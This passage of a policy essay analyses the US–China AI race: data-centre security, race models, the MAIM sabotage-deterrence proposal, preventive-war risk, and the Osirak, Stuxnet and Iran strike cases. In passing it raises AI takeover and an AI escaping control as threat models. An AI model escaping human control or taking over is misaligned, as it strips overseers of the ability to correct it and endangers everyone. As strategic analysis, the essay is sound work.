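Marsh's other objection is that better security could speed up the race. Whether it would depends on how likely theft is and how much the developer would lose from it. Suppose a developer can spend 10 units on a more advanced model, which is worth 30 if the developer keeps it to itself and 5 if a rival steals it. The project is worthwhile if the chance of theft is below 80%, so security that cuts the chance from 90% to 20% would persuade the developer to go ahead. If the chance started at 60%, the developer would have gone ahead anyway, and cutting it to 20% would only raise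 the expected profit.

AI companies look much more like the second case. They plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, even though outside experts keep warning that the companies can't keep state spies out. One likely reason is that they would keep most of their customers after a theft by Chinese intelligence. If so, better security would do little to speed them up.

Governments may behave differently, because a government that wants an advantage over China loses much of what it paid for if China gets the model too. Harris and Harris argue that the US has "no lead for us to lose" until it secures its AI companies. A president who believed this might hesitate to pay for a crash programme that China could copy. Good security would remove that reason to hesitate, so the objection is strongest for a government-led race.

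Securing data centres could also change China's incentives. China has less need to spend on matching American models if it can copy them cheaply, so preventing theft might lead it to invest more in its own research. This would increase competition over the long run, although Chinese developers would lose the help of stolen models in the meantime. I would not put much weight on either effect without evidence of how Chinese developers use stolen work.

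A successful theft could wipe out most of the US lead in AI capability overnight. IFP puts that lead at about eight months and thinks better policy might, in the best case, extend it to more than two years. It argues that a safer lead would make it easier for companies to move computing power from automated AI research to alignment and security.

### What the formal models find

The best-known formal model of this problem is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses how careful to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its level of care, so care slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and the chance that its AI is safe equals its level of care.

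If two teams each think the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster, and both know how capable the other is, the leader can be only as careful as its lead is large without risking defeat. With capabilities of 1.4 and 1.1, the lead is 0.3. If the leader chose a level of care above 0.3, the other team could win by dropping all precautions. The leader therefore chooses 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. With a lead of 0.9, the risk would be 10%. If theft made the teams equally capable, neither could take any care without risking defeat, and disaster would be certain.

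The model's most surprising result is that information can make the race more dangerous. The table shows the model's average risk of disaster for two bitter enemies whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a given maximum.

| What each team knows | Maximum capability of 1 | Maximum capability of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its own capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% |
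| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

This is only a weak argument for secrecy, and so for SL5. The large drop in risk comes when teams don't know even their own capability, and real developers have a fair idea of theirs. Stopping leaks would at most move the teams from the bottom row to the middle one, which in this example lowers the risk by nine percentage points or not at all. It matters far more to stop a thief from closing the gap.

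*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, examines the same question for states that must also trade safety against speed. Its answer is less one-sided: knowing more about a rival can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on the circumstances. The earlier model helps explain this, because a team that learns it is far ahead can take more care, while two teams that learn they are level have reason to cut corners.

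Both models make a clearer case for protecting a lead than for hiding it. But they can't settle Marsh's worry about incentives. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team's capability is fixed before the race begins, so a team that feels safe from theft cannot decide to invest more. The model also assumes that the leader fears disaster and will use its lead to improve safety. A leader that underestimates the danger might use a protected lead to go faster.

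### Security and inspection

Coe and Vaynman look at a different effect of secrecy in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). In their model, two rivals could both save money by agreeing to limit their weapons, but each needs to see enough of the other's activities to catch cheating. What inspectors see can also help their own side in a war. A visit to count missiles, for example, may reveal where to aim. A deal is possible only if each country can reveal enough to expose any cheating and still be safe. Otherwise both sides keep arming, even though both would prefer a deal they could trust.

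Inspections are especially risky at AI data centres, because an inspector visiting a poorly protected site might leave with the model or a map of the site's weak points. An SL5 site could reduce this risk. If the weights are kept in an enclave with a very slow connection to the outside, inspectors could count chips or check records elsewhere in the building with much less chance of stealing the model.

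Some agreements may be impossible to enforce without this kind of security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers how one country could monitor another's use of trained models. Inspectors would have to know about every copy in use, because a hidden copy could run anywhere. One promising approach is to confine the weights to a few sites and let the other country verify that the security there could stop even insiders from taking a copy.

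A site that admits no foreign inspectors would have the opposite effect. China would know that the Americans had a large, well-guarded data centre but could do little to check what it was for. Under the task force's draft, only staff in the highest security tier may enter the protected areas unescorted, so Chinese inspectors would need at least an escort. The building would also need equipment that the inspectors could trust but could not use for spying. Like the rest of SL5, these arrangements would be easier to plan before construction than to add during a crisis.

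## Preparing to sabotage a rival's AI projects

A government that could disrupt another country's AI projects, for instance by cyberattack, might use the capability in several ways. Under Marsh's Plan B, the United States would sabotage Chinese projects to preserve its own lead. The plan requires a lead of a year, and IFP estimates the lead at eight months, so an attack that set China back by four months would make up the difference. Sabotage could also allow more time for safety research if a rival were close to building something dangerous. Or the United States could hold the capability in reserve, as a threat that might persuade China to negotiate and then to keep to an agreement.

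Carrying out an attack requires different preparations from threatening one. A government that plans to attack has good reason to hide its methods, because the target would otherwise fix the weaknesses they exploit. But if the goal is deterrence, the government has to convince its rival that an attack would work.

Marsh is unenthusiastic about actually carrying out attacks. He thinks the leading country in an intelligence explosion could hand control to a superhuman AI, sabotage rival countries, or make a deal with them. In his view, handing over control would probably lead to an AI takeover, while sabotage would gain much less time than a deal and could plausibly start a world war.

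### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for keeping the peace through threats of sabotage is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, published it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, also covers keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and making the United States more competitive. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restated the argument that September in reply to critics. It has four premises:

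1. **A bid for AI dominance threatens rivals' survival.** If the bidder keeps control of a superintelligence, it could develop weapons that overwhelm everyone else and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. If it loses control, the AI endangers everyone. Rivals cannot rely on a promise of peaceful use.
2. **Rivals can detect the bid in time.** Frontier AI needs huge data centres that give off a lot of heat, and most companies' security is too lax to keep out state spies. The main activity to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give a recursion months to years to produce superintelligence.
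3. **Rivals can disable the project.** The hardware costs billions of dollars, is hard to put underground and depends on fragile supply chains.
4. **The prospect of sabotage deters the bid.** A government that expects its rivals to wreck a project has little to gain from starting it, so it holds back or negotiates.

The threats would rise in steps, from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres and, as a last resort, wider hostilities. David Abecassis, giving his own views on the proposal in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM*, sees two uses for this escalation ladder. It gives the target a chance to back down, and it lets an attacker who is unsure what will work try milder measures first. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want rivals to discuss which projects alarm them, build data centres away from cities, and avoid fortifying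 AI projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation.

MAIM differs from Plan B because it leaves both countries vulnerable to sabotage. The United States is ahead, so American projects would be the most likely targets, and a US government that accepted MAIM would have to leave them exposed to Chinese sabotage. Under Plan B, it would protect its own projects and attack China's. By MAIM's reasoning, Beijing could fairly treat that as a bid for dominance. MAIM is also hard to reconcile with SL5 data centres, which are meant to keep foreign states out. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that accepting MAIM could lock in today's balance of power, which Washington may not want.

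### Prevention instead of retaliation

The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, but the resemblance is limited.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Act to deter | A nuclear attack | A bid for AI dominance |
| Response | Retaliation after the attack | Sabotage before the project succeeds |
| Warning | A launch is easy to see | Progress is gradual and partly hidden |
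| Chance that the response works | Very high | Unknown |
| What has to survive | Weapons for a second strike | The ability to reach the rival's project |

Wildeford and Delaney object that, under MAIM, nobody might know who was behind an attack and a victim might be unable to hit back. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that Wildeford and Delaney are judging prevention by the standards of retaliation. This answers the objection about attribution, because a company that expects someone to ruin its training run has a reason not to start, even if it could never identify the saboteur.

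It does not answer a deeper objection from Michael Mazarr, a RAND strategist, who argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. The nuclear peace held because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both being ready to do so. A nuclear power that is unsure whether an attack is coming can wait, because enough of its weapons will survive to retaliate. Under MAIM, a country that waits too long may face a superintelligence able to block its attack.

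An older proposal is closer to the nuclear model. Baum and colleagues suggested in 2022 that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). Such threats would protect the projects that must stay vulnerable for MAIM to work.

### Detecting a bid in time

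The fullest case against the second premise is Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Spies can count chips and data centres, but these may be poor guides to progress if better algorithms matter as much. Senior US officials said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having spent far less than American companies spend on frontier models.

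Arnold adds that a breakthrough might come too fast for intelligence agencies to confirm, and that they would have to watch many sites at many companies. Monitoring could itself cause trouble, because a rival cannot easily tell it from theft. An agent who learns how far the rival has got may also learn how to catch up. A government that fears sabotage also has a motive to spread false information that makes its projects look less advanced.

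If the United States misses a real bid, China could gain the dominance that MAIM is supposed to prevent, but if it mistakes a Chinese cloud-computing project for a bid, it could start a needless conflict. Suppose, with invented figures, that China makes a real bid in 5% of years, and that American intelligence spots 90% of real bids and raises a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. Even with agencies this good, about two in three alarms would be false, because real bids are rare.

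It may also be unclear what counts as a bid. Abecassis worries about "salami slicing", in which a country advances in steps too small to justify a response, as do Wildeford and Delaney. Recent progress looks much like this. By OpenAI's estimate, its agents' success rate on short research tasks doubled in seven months, but no single month was an obvious time for China to object. Abecassis notes that a model built for ordinary programming also gets better at AI research, so there may be no separate programme to find. Developers can also make a model much more capable after its main training, in ways they do not fully foresee.

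Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge number of AIs designing their successors without human help would clearly cross the line, and that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, but nobody has taken down the US power grid. Governments could clarify their limits through continuing talks, and if talks failed, a mild act of sabotage would serve as a warning.

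Their example shows that a vague threat can deter, but both governments would notice a blackout, whereas they could disagree for months about whether a company's AI research had become fully autonomous. The same American policy also makes Chinese threats less believable. Wildeford and Delaney cite a 2018 version of it and argue that Beijing might prefer risking American dominance to risking nuclear war.

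Hendrycks and Khoja expect inspections and other transparency measures to eventually work better than spying, and they think the threat of sabotage would give governments a reason to accept them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a government can't make the threat unless it can see when its rival crosses the line, and it might need the inspections to see that. A government could avoid this problem by relying at first on what its spies can already learn, which is plausible while security at AI companies remains poor. SL5 security would keep much of that information from spies.

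Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at advanced chip factories or at concentrations of computing power large enough for frontier AI, which are much easier to see. But a limit on them would delay useful AI, and both countries already have large AI data centres, so they would have to agree to stop or scale back work under way.

### What an attack would achieve

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) was RAND's first response to MAIM, published the same month MAIM appeared. In Mazarr's later summary, it argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. But stopping one project might take far fewer attacks, because only a few sites can train a frontier model. RAND's objection is strongest if the work can move elsewhere after an attack.

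A sabotaged AI project can probably recover. Its developers can go back to the last good checkpoint, and they can rebuild a data centre or rent space in another. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached.

An attack on hardware would also leave researchers' knowledge intact. Sytsma (2026) finds in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that once someone has demonstrated an AI capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. A second attempt might therefore need fewer chips than the first. Hendrycks and Khoja say powerful states could cut off supplies of the best AI hardware for months or years, which would partly address this problem. A cut-off would hurt the target most after an attack, when it needed replacements.

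A delay is still useful, but how useful depends on what the attacker wants. If the United States led by eight months, an attack that delayed China by six months would extend the lead to 14, and a Chinese reply that delayed the United States by six months would cut it back to eight. The exchange would not help Plan B, but it would give both countries six more months before the most dangerous systems arrived, which could help if safety researchers still had the computing power to use the time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) counts this mutual slowdown as an advantage of deterrence over racing.

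Abecassis has seen such exchanges in tabletop exercises, where players act out an AI race. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. He had yet to see spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development. He admits that the sample is small, and the results depend on what the organisers assume about sabotage.

### Whether the threat would deter

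The RAND team also doubted that the threat would deter a determined government. If the punishment for pursuing superintelligence is losing the project, giving up the project to avoid punishment results in the same loss.

A made-up example shows how hard this makes deterrence. Suppose a successful project is worth 100 units to a government and costs 5, and the government cares only about the average outcome. It will go ahead unless sabotage has at least a 95% chance of stopping it. If sabotage works only 60% of the time, the project is still worth 35 units on average, and a rival would have to threaten at least that much further damage to prevent it. Abecassis fears that MAIM would have to rely on such threats, against targets unrelated to AI, and that they would be far more likely to lead to war. He also accepts that loss-averse leaders might back down sooner than this calculation implies.

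Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably reply that MAIM need not stop all AI development. If rivals threaten only the riskiest methods, a government can still choose safer ones. Suppose slower research under human control would bring 60 units for the same cost and provoke no sabotage. Autonomous research would then be the worse choice if sabotage had more than a 40% chance of stopping it. An alternative that rivals tolerate therefore makes deterrence much easier, even when sabotage is unreliable.

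But rivals would have to tell the two kinds of research apart. The same chips can run either, and companies are gradually handing more of their research to AI. The reply solves much of the problem of weak sabotage but makes good information about what happens inside a project even more important.

### Is the danger there anyway?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics blame MAIM for tensions that come from the race itself. Spies and military hackers will study a rival's data centres whatever anyone publishes about deterrence, because that is their job. Without MAIM, they think, two frightened and poorly informed governments would sabotage each other with no agreed limits. MAIM would at least add communication and a series of warnings.

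A game-theory study partly supports this. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a single-round prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China each choose whether to cooperate or sabotage the other. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each country does better by choosing sabotage whatever its rival does, so both choose it. Instability increases when Root adds the prospect of "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes. It may decrease when the model includes dangers that both countries share, such as misuse or a misaligned AI, because these could create conditions for cooperation.

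Root's model therefore supports the prediction that rivals will turn to sabotage, but not the hope that the result will be stable. It also assumes that both governments see the race in these terms, and Mazarr thinks that neither does so far. American officials assume they can stay ahead, and most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a long competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven advances, with no single moment when one country could subdue the other. He accepts that governments that are now calm could become fearful if a sharp threshold did appear.

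If Mazarr is right, preparing openly for sabotage could make each government fear something that would not otherwise have worried it. Hendrycks and Khoja say both countries are already preparing, in which case it is unclear how much a larger American effort would add to deterrence. Their case is stronger for rules and talks about the capability than for expanding it. But they also argue that governments will not hurry to accept inspections without pressure, which limits what talks can achieve.

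### Hardening and hiding

A government that expects sabotage will try to protect its projects, and this could undo the deterrence. The process might go as follows, with either country in either role:

1. The United States prepares to sabotage Chinese AI projects, and China finds out or guesses.
2. China isolates the projects from outside networks, spreads them over more sites or moves them underground.
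3. American spies learn less about the projects, and covert sabotage and cyberattacks become less likely to work.
4. Washington must either tolerate projects it cannot see or threaten to bomb them on weak evidence.
5. The threat of bombing gives China more reason to protect and hide its work.

The fourth step is the most dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became able to withstand cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone. Rehman and colleagues feared that rivals would watch each other with near-paranoia, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

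In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM agreed that a state could subvert it by hardening and dispersing its chips, concealing its progress, or threatening all-out retaliation. The commenter suggested that rivals could threaten any attempt to build a large underground data centre. Such a site under construction would be easier to spot than an algorithm, but its owner would probably regard an attack on it as an act of war.

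Hendrycks and Khoja add that hardening takes money and time away from research, so it slows a bid for dominance even if no one attacks. They also think that a country that fortifies its projects and refuses inspections would give ample proof of hostile intentions.

The drawbacks of hardening data centres may be smaller than this suggests. Even full-scale SL5 facilities would cost a fraction of what AI companies plan to spend on data centres, and the delays and restrictions on staff would probably be a greater burden than the expense. Hardening is also weak evidence of hostile intent, because companies have good reason to protect their models from theft. Many of the same defences work against both spies and saboteurs, so a Chinese analyst could not easily tell which of them an American SL5 site was built to stop.

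A country would struggle to protect an AI project fully against both theft and missiles. Training a model across several sites makes the project harder to destroy but gives spies more places to get in, and may be infeasible under SL5 protection.

Hardening data centres also takes years. If AI research becomes largely automated in 2027, it will mostly run in today's exposed data centres, which would still be easy targets for sabotage. If progress is slower, rivals will have time to protect their projects, and a sabotage capability could lose much of its value after already making them more secretive.

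Some RAND analysts support hardening AI projects against attack but would drop the threats of sabotage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand attacks and prepare defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr would add formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI projects. If an attack could not achieve much, neither country would feel pressure to strike before it was too late.

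This is a more stable arrangement than MAIM if the main danger is a pre-emptive attack. It does less to protect against an AI project that is itself dangerous, because outsiders would have fewer means of stopping the project. Mazarr also wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI while hiding and dispersing parts of its own. If China did the same, each government would find it harder to foresee an accident in the other's data centres, and a pledge not to attack would protect neither from an AI that had escaped control.

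## Whether threats of sabotage provoke war or speed up the target

A country that prepares to sabotage a rival's AI projects might frighten the rival into attacking first, or into working faster and in secret. The theory of preventive war deals with the first danger, and attacks on nuclear programmes in Iraq and Iran offer some evidence about the second.

### Why a country might attack before it falls behind

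A preventive attack targets a danger that is still some way off. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 was preventive, because Iraq had no bomb and might not have had one for years. When Israel struck Egyptian forces massing in the Sinai in 1967, the strike was pre-emptive, because it expected an attack very soon.

The problem of trusting a rival that is growing stronger, which Robert Powell described in 2006, can cause war as well as failed talks. If the balance of power will shift far and fast enough, the country that will end up weaker may do better to fight while it still can.

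Patell and Guest give a simple condition for when China would do better to attack the United States over AI. Suppose China expects the United States to gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI, and an attack now would prevent it. China would lose 30 units in a war, and 100 if the United States used its advantage to destroy China's sovereignty. China then does better to attack if it thinks the chance of the United States using its advantage this way is above 30%. An American promise of restraint helps only if it keeps China's estimate below that level.

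The model assumes that the advantage will arrive and that the attack will work. Dropping both assumptions makes an attack much harder to justify. In the invented cases below, subjugation still counts as a harm of 100, and the expected harm avoided is 100 multiplied by the three probabilities.

| Situation | Chance of a decisive advantage | Chance the rival abuses it | Chance an attack prevents it | Expected harm avoided | Cost of attacking | Is attacking worthwhile? |
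|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical leaders | 10% | 50% | 80% | 4 | 30 | No |
| Convinced leaders | 90% | 50% | 80% | 36 | 30 | Yes |
| Convinced leaders, dispersed data centres | 90% | 50% | 40% | 18 | 30 | No |
| Convinced leaders, nuclear retaliation likely | 90% | 50% | 80% | 36 | 80 | No |

A cyberattack that was just as likely to work but left the attacker only 3 units worse off would be worthwhile even for the sceptical leaders. This suggests that covert sabotage could become common while open war stayed rare, and that much of the danger comes from sabotage that escalates. The calculation leaves out the possibility that a failed attack would make the rival more hostile.

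### How likely analysts think an attack is

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who proposed MAIM, expect rivals to meet any aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, because they might not survive if they waited. Patell and Guest place these three at the high end of published views on how likely preventive conflict is, and Zachary Burdette and his colleagues at RAND at the low end.

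The RAND work began with Burdette and Demelash's framework in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applied the framework to three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. The risk depends on the shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

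In a separate article, Burdette and three colleagues examined six ways AI could lead to a major war, including preventive attack, and thought none was likely to trigger one directly. According to RAND's summary, leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight reduce the risk further.

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Most of the sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors have in mind falls well short of war, and they describe a rival that has already decided a bid for dominance is under way. The RAND researchers agree that the danger is greatest when leaders expect explosive growth and a decisive, lasting military advantage. The two sides differ mainly over how likely leaders are to come to believe this, and whether leaders could act on that belief without starting a nuclear war.

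Two historical cases give some support to the low estimate. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it. American officials considered striking China's nuclear facilities in the early 1960s, but China tested its first bomb in 1964 without being attacked. In both cases, everyone knew the weapon was real. But the cases are only partly reassuring about AI, because a first Soviet or Chinese bomb did not threaten to make every American weapon useless.

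The RAND study also found that a preventive attack was more likely to be aimed at preserving a monopoly on AGI than at stopping a rival from gaining one. This is plausible, because a country that already had AGI would know what the technology could do and might expect to win. The United States would be in a similar position under Marsh's Plan B. The leading country might therefore be the most tempted to use force, although discussions of preventive war usually focus on the country that is falling behind.

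*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, is more pessimistic, citing a war game of a race to superintelligence in which the runners-up regularly entered direct military conflict. Players don't have to live with the results of a nuclear exchange, so this is weak evidence about what governments would do. Katzke and Futerman also argue that China might hold back from attacking if it thought it had a good enough chance of winning the race. But this would require a dangerously close race, with nearly all resources going into capability. A lead large enough to leave time for safety research might therefore be the most likely to provoke an attack.

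The most recent attempt to weigh the two sides is *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026). They find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think it might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. The risk would be highest if the rival's AI systems were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

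They also raise two dangers that do not depend on anyone planning a preventive war. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race could make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into a war. A country could also enter a confrontation unaware that an enemy's covert cyberattack had already compromised its systems, so both governments might expect to win. A secret sabotage capability, unlike a declared one, therefore makes its owner more confident without making the target more cautious.

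### A real advantage or a feared one

Fear of a decisive strategic advantage can cause a war even if no such advantage is possible. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. *Against racing to AGI* argues that the belief that AGI would bring a decisive advantage is enough to give countries a reason to attack. Rendall and his co-authors add that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make governments quick to use force in a crisis.

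Analysts disagree about whether the advantage is possible. One fear is that AI could find the submarines that carry much of a country's nuclear deterrent. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI has made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040, before the last of twelve planned American submarines had entered service, the field would have made about a century's worth of progress at today's pace. They offer this as an illustration, not a forecast.

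James Fearon, who set out the bargaining model, doubts that AI would undo nuclear deterrence. According to Rendall and colleagues, his chapter in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to use AI this way, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. A navy that feared better sensors could build decoys or change how its submarines operate. It is harder to say whether it could do so in time if the sensors improved ten times faster than planned.

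For now, the fear may be limited because policymakers, Rendall and colleagues think, are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. This makes them less likely to attack, but also less alert to the danger of losing control of AI. Their complacency may not last. Donald Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a Chinese planner might reasonably worry about what would happen to the loser. The retired American general Jack Shanahan told the OpenAI researchers that decision-makers were torn between claims that AI would end the human race and claims that it couldn't add four-digit numbers.

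In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) asks, without answering, whether people who advise governments should explain how powerful AI may become if leaders who believe them are more likely to attack. Keeping officials ignorant would be a poor safeguard, because a breakthrough could suddenly change their minds when they had made no preparations. Spreading data centres out and protecting them, as the RAND paper suggests, would be better because an attack would achieve less. In the table, the two rows where attacking costs 30 and the leaders are convinced differ in how much an attack would achieve.

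### Iraq after Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before it started operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb.

The political scientist Dan Reiter questioned in 2005 how much danger the attack had removed. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons. International inspectors and French technicians would have had a good chance of noticing any attempt, and France controlled the fuel supply.

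Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) goes further, using Iraqi sources. Before the attack, she argues, Iraq was drifting towards the ability to build a bomb but had no organised programme to build one. Afterwards Saddam Hussein ordered a secret weapons programme based on enriching uranium. Ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb, and only the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped it.

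According to the most quoted figures, the programme grew from 400 to 7,000 staff and from $400 million to $10 billion. These figures come from Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected and whose reliability others have questioned. The exact numbers deserve little trust, but inspectors did find a large hidden programme after the war.

Defenders of the strike reply that Iraq wanted a bomb anyway and that enrichment was a slow way to get one. Without the strike, they argue, Saddam might have had nuclear weapons when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. The dispute depends on what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor, which nobody can observe. The strike closed off one route to a bomb, but it also seems to have made the programme larger, and it pushed the work out of inspectors' sight.

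### Stuxnet

The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while their operators saw normal readings. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have built it, though neither has officially admitted it.

The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that the worm destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges at the plant. Iran replaced them within months, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Estimates of the delay vary, partly because centrifuges of that design often broke down even without sabotage.

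There is little sign that Stuxnet by itself made Iran's nuclear programme much larger, although Iran tightened its computer security. It did not drive the work underground either. Iran had already begun building its buried enrichment plant at Fordow, which Western leaders revealed in 2009, before anyone had identified the worm. Inspectors kept visiting Natanz throughout, and their centrifuge counts are the main reason outsiders can estimate the damage.

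Of the three cases, Stuxnet did the least damage and provoked the mildest reaction. It also stayed secret long enough for Iran to mistake the sabotage for ordinary breakdowns. A government trying to deter a rival would have to give up some of this secrecy, because the rival has to know the threat exists.

### The 2025 strikes on Iran

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025. Nine days later, the United States attacked the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had been monitoring the programme, estimated that Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. That uranium would need little further enrichment to reach weapons grade, and by the agency's measure it would then be enough for about ten bombs.

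Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites. A leaked early assessment by American military intelligence found that they had delayed the nuclear programme by only months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Both estimates depend on whether Iran could recover its uranium and how many centrifuges it had elsewhere.

The effect on inspections was clearer. In early July Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and the agency withdrew its remaining inspectors. Some later returned to sites that had not been bombed. But in November 2025 the agency reported that it could no longer account for Iran's enriched uranium at the bombed sites, and that its checks on that uranium were long overdue.

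The strikes therefore delayed the programme and hid what was left of it. There is no good evidence that they made it larger, and Iran would find it hard to expand the programme under the threat of more bombing. The United States and Israel did attack Iran again at the end of February 2026. They had already destroyed much of the programme's equipment, but still had reason to fear it because they were uncertain about the uranium.

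### Drones over data centres

The 2026 war also brought attacks on commercial data centres. Amazon reported in March that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks caused structural damage, cut power and disrupted cloud services. Amazon advised customers in the region to consider moving their work elsewhere.

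Fars, an Iranian news agency with ties to the Revolutionary Guards, said the attack in Bahrain was meant to reveal how such sites supported enemy forces. The episode shows that a country under attack may treat an American company's data centres as targets, and that relatively cheap weapons can put them out of action. But nothing in Amazon's account suggests the drones were aimed at a frontier AI project, so this was not a preventive attack of the kind that worries Katzke and Futerman.

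Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf are weaker evidence about how easily an attacker could stop AI development. Cloud customers can often move their software to another region because they need only ordinary servers. A developer whose training run depends on many thousands of connected chips has fewer alternatives. But Iran was already at war when it struck, whereas a Chinese strike on a data centre in Texas would be an attack on American soil by a nuclear power.

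### What carries over to AI

The biggest difference from the nuclear cases is that Iraq and Iran, unlike the United States and China, could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. This helps explain why their enemies were willing to bomb them. The cases therefore provide little evidence about whether the United States or China would risk openly attacking the other. They are more useful for judging how the target might respond to sabotage that stopped short of war.

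Iraq's reaction seems the most relevant to China. Rendall and his co-authors write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American attack could persuade Chinese leaders that the technology matters more than they had thought, as the strike on Osirak seems to have turned Iraq's vague interest into an organised programme. American companies have less room to react this way because they are already spending so heavily.

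A larger programme is more likely to outweigh the delay when more work remains. Suppose an attack costs China six months but prompts its government to add enough money and staff to work 50% faster. A project with three years left would then need 24 months plus the six lost, and would finish six months early. A project with one year left would need eight months plus six, and would finish two months late. The two effects cancel out when 18 months of work remain. Sabotage is therefore more likely to backfire early in a race, when leaders may be most willing to try it because the stakes still seem low.

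These figures assume that China could use the extra money quickly. It might not be able to, because it is short of advanced chips and training more staff takes time. Iraq had ten years to rebuild after Osirak, but if AI research becomes largely automated in 2027, a rival would have far less time to respond to an attack before the most dangerous systems arrived.

A threat could also make a developer hurry before any attack. If a superintelligence could block an attack, as Mazarr expects, the target's safest course might be to cut testing and finish sooner. But hardening a project against attack takes time, so a developer cannot easily do that and hurry too. A government that expected an attack within months would probably hurry, while one that expected years of hostility would have more reason to harden its project.

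Iran had admitted international inspectors for decades before it suspended cooperation after the 2025 strikes. No international inspectors visit AI data centres yet, so after an attack the United States and China would instead lose the chance to agree on such visits, along with much of what each now learns from the other's published research. China would have to admit inspectors for the first time, to sites it had just learned the United States was prepared to attack.

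## Export controls on AI chips

The US government can use export controls to slow Chinese AI projects without attacking them, and since 2022 it has tried to deny them advanced chips. Supporters hope the controls will keep the United States ahead as AI becomes more dangerous. Critics fear that the controls make chips harder to track and persuade the Chinese government that it is in a race.

### The rules since 2022

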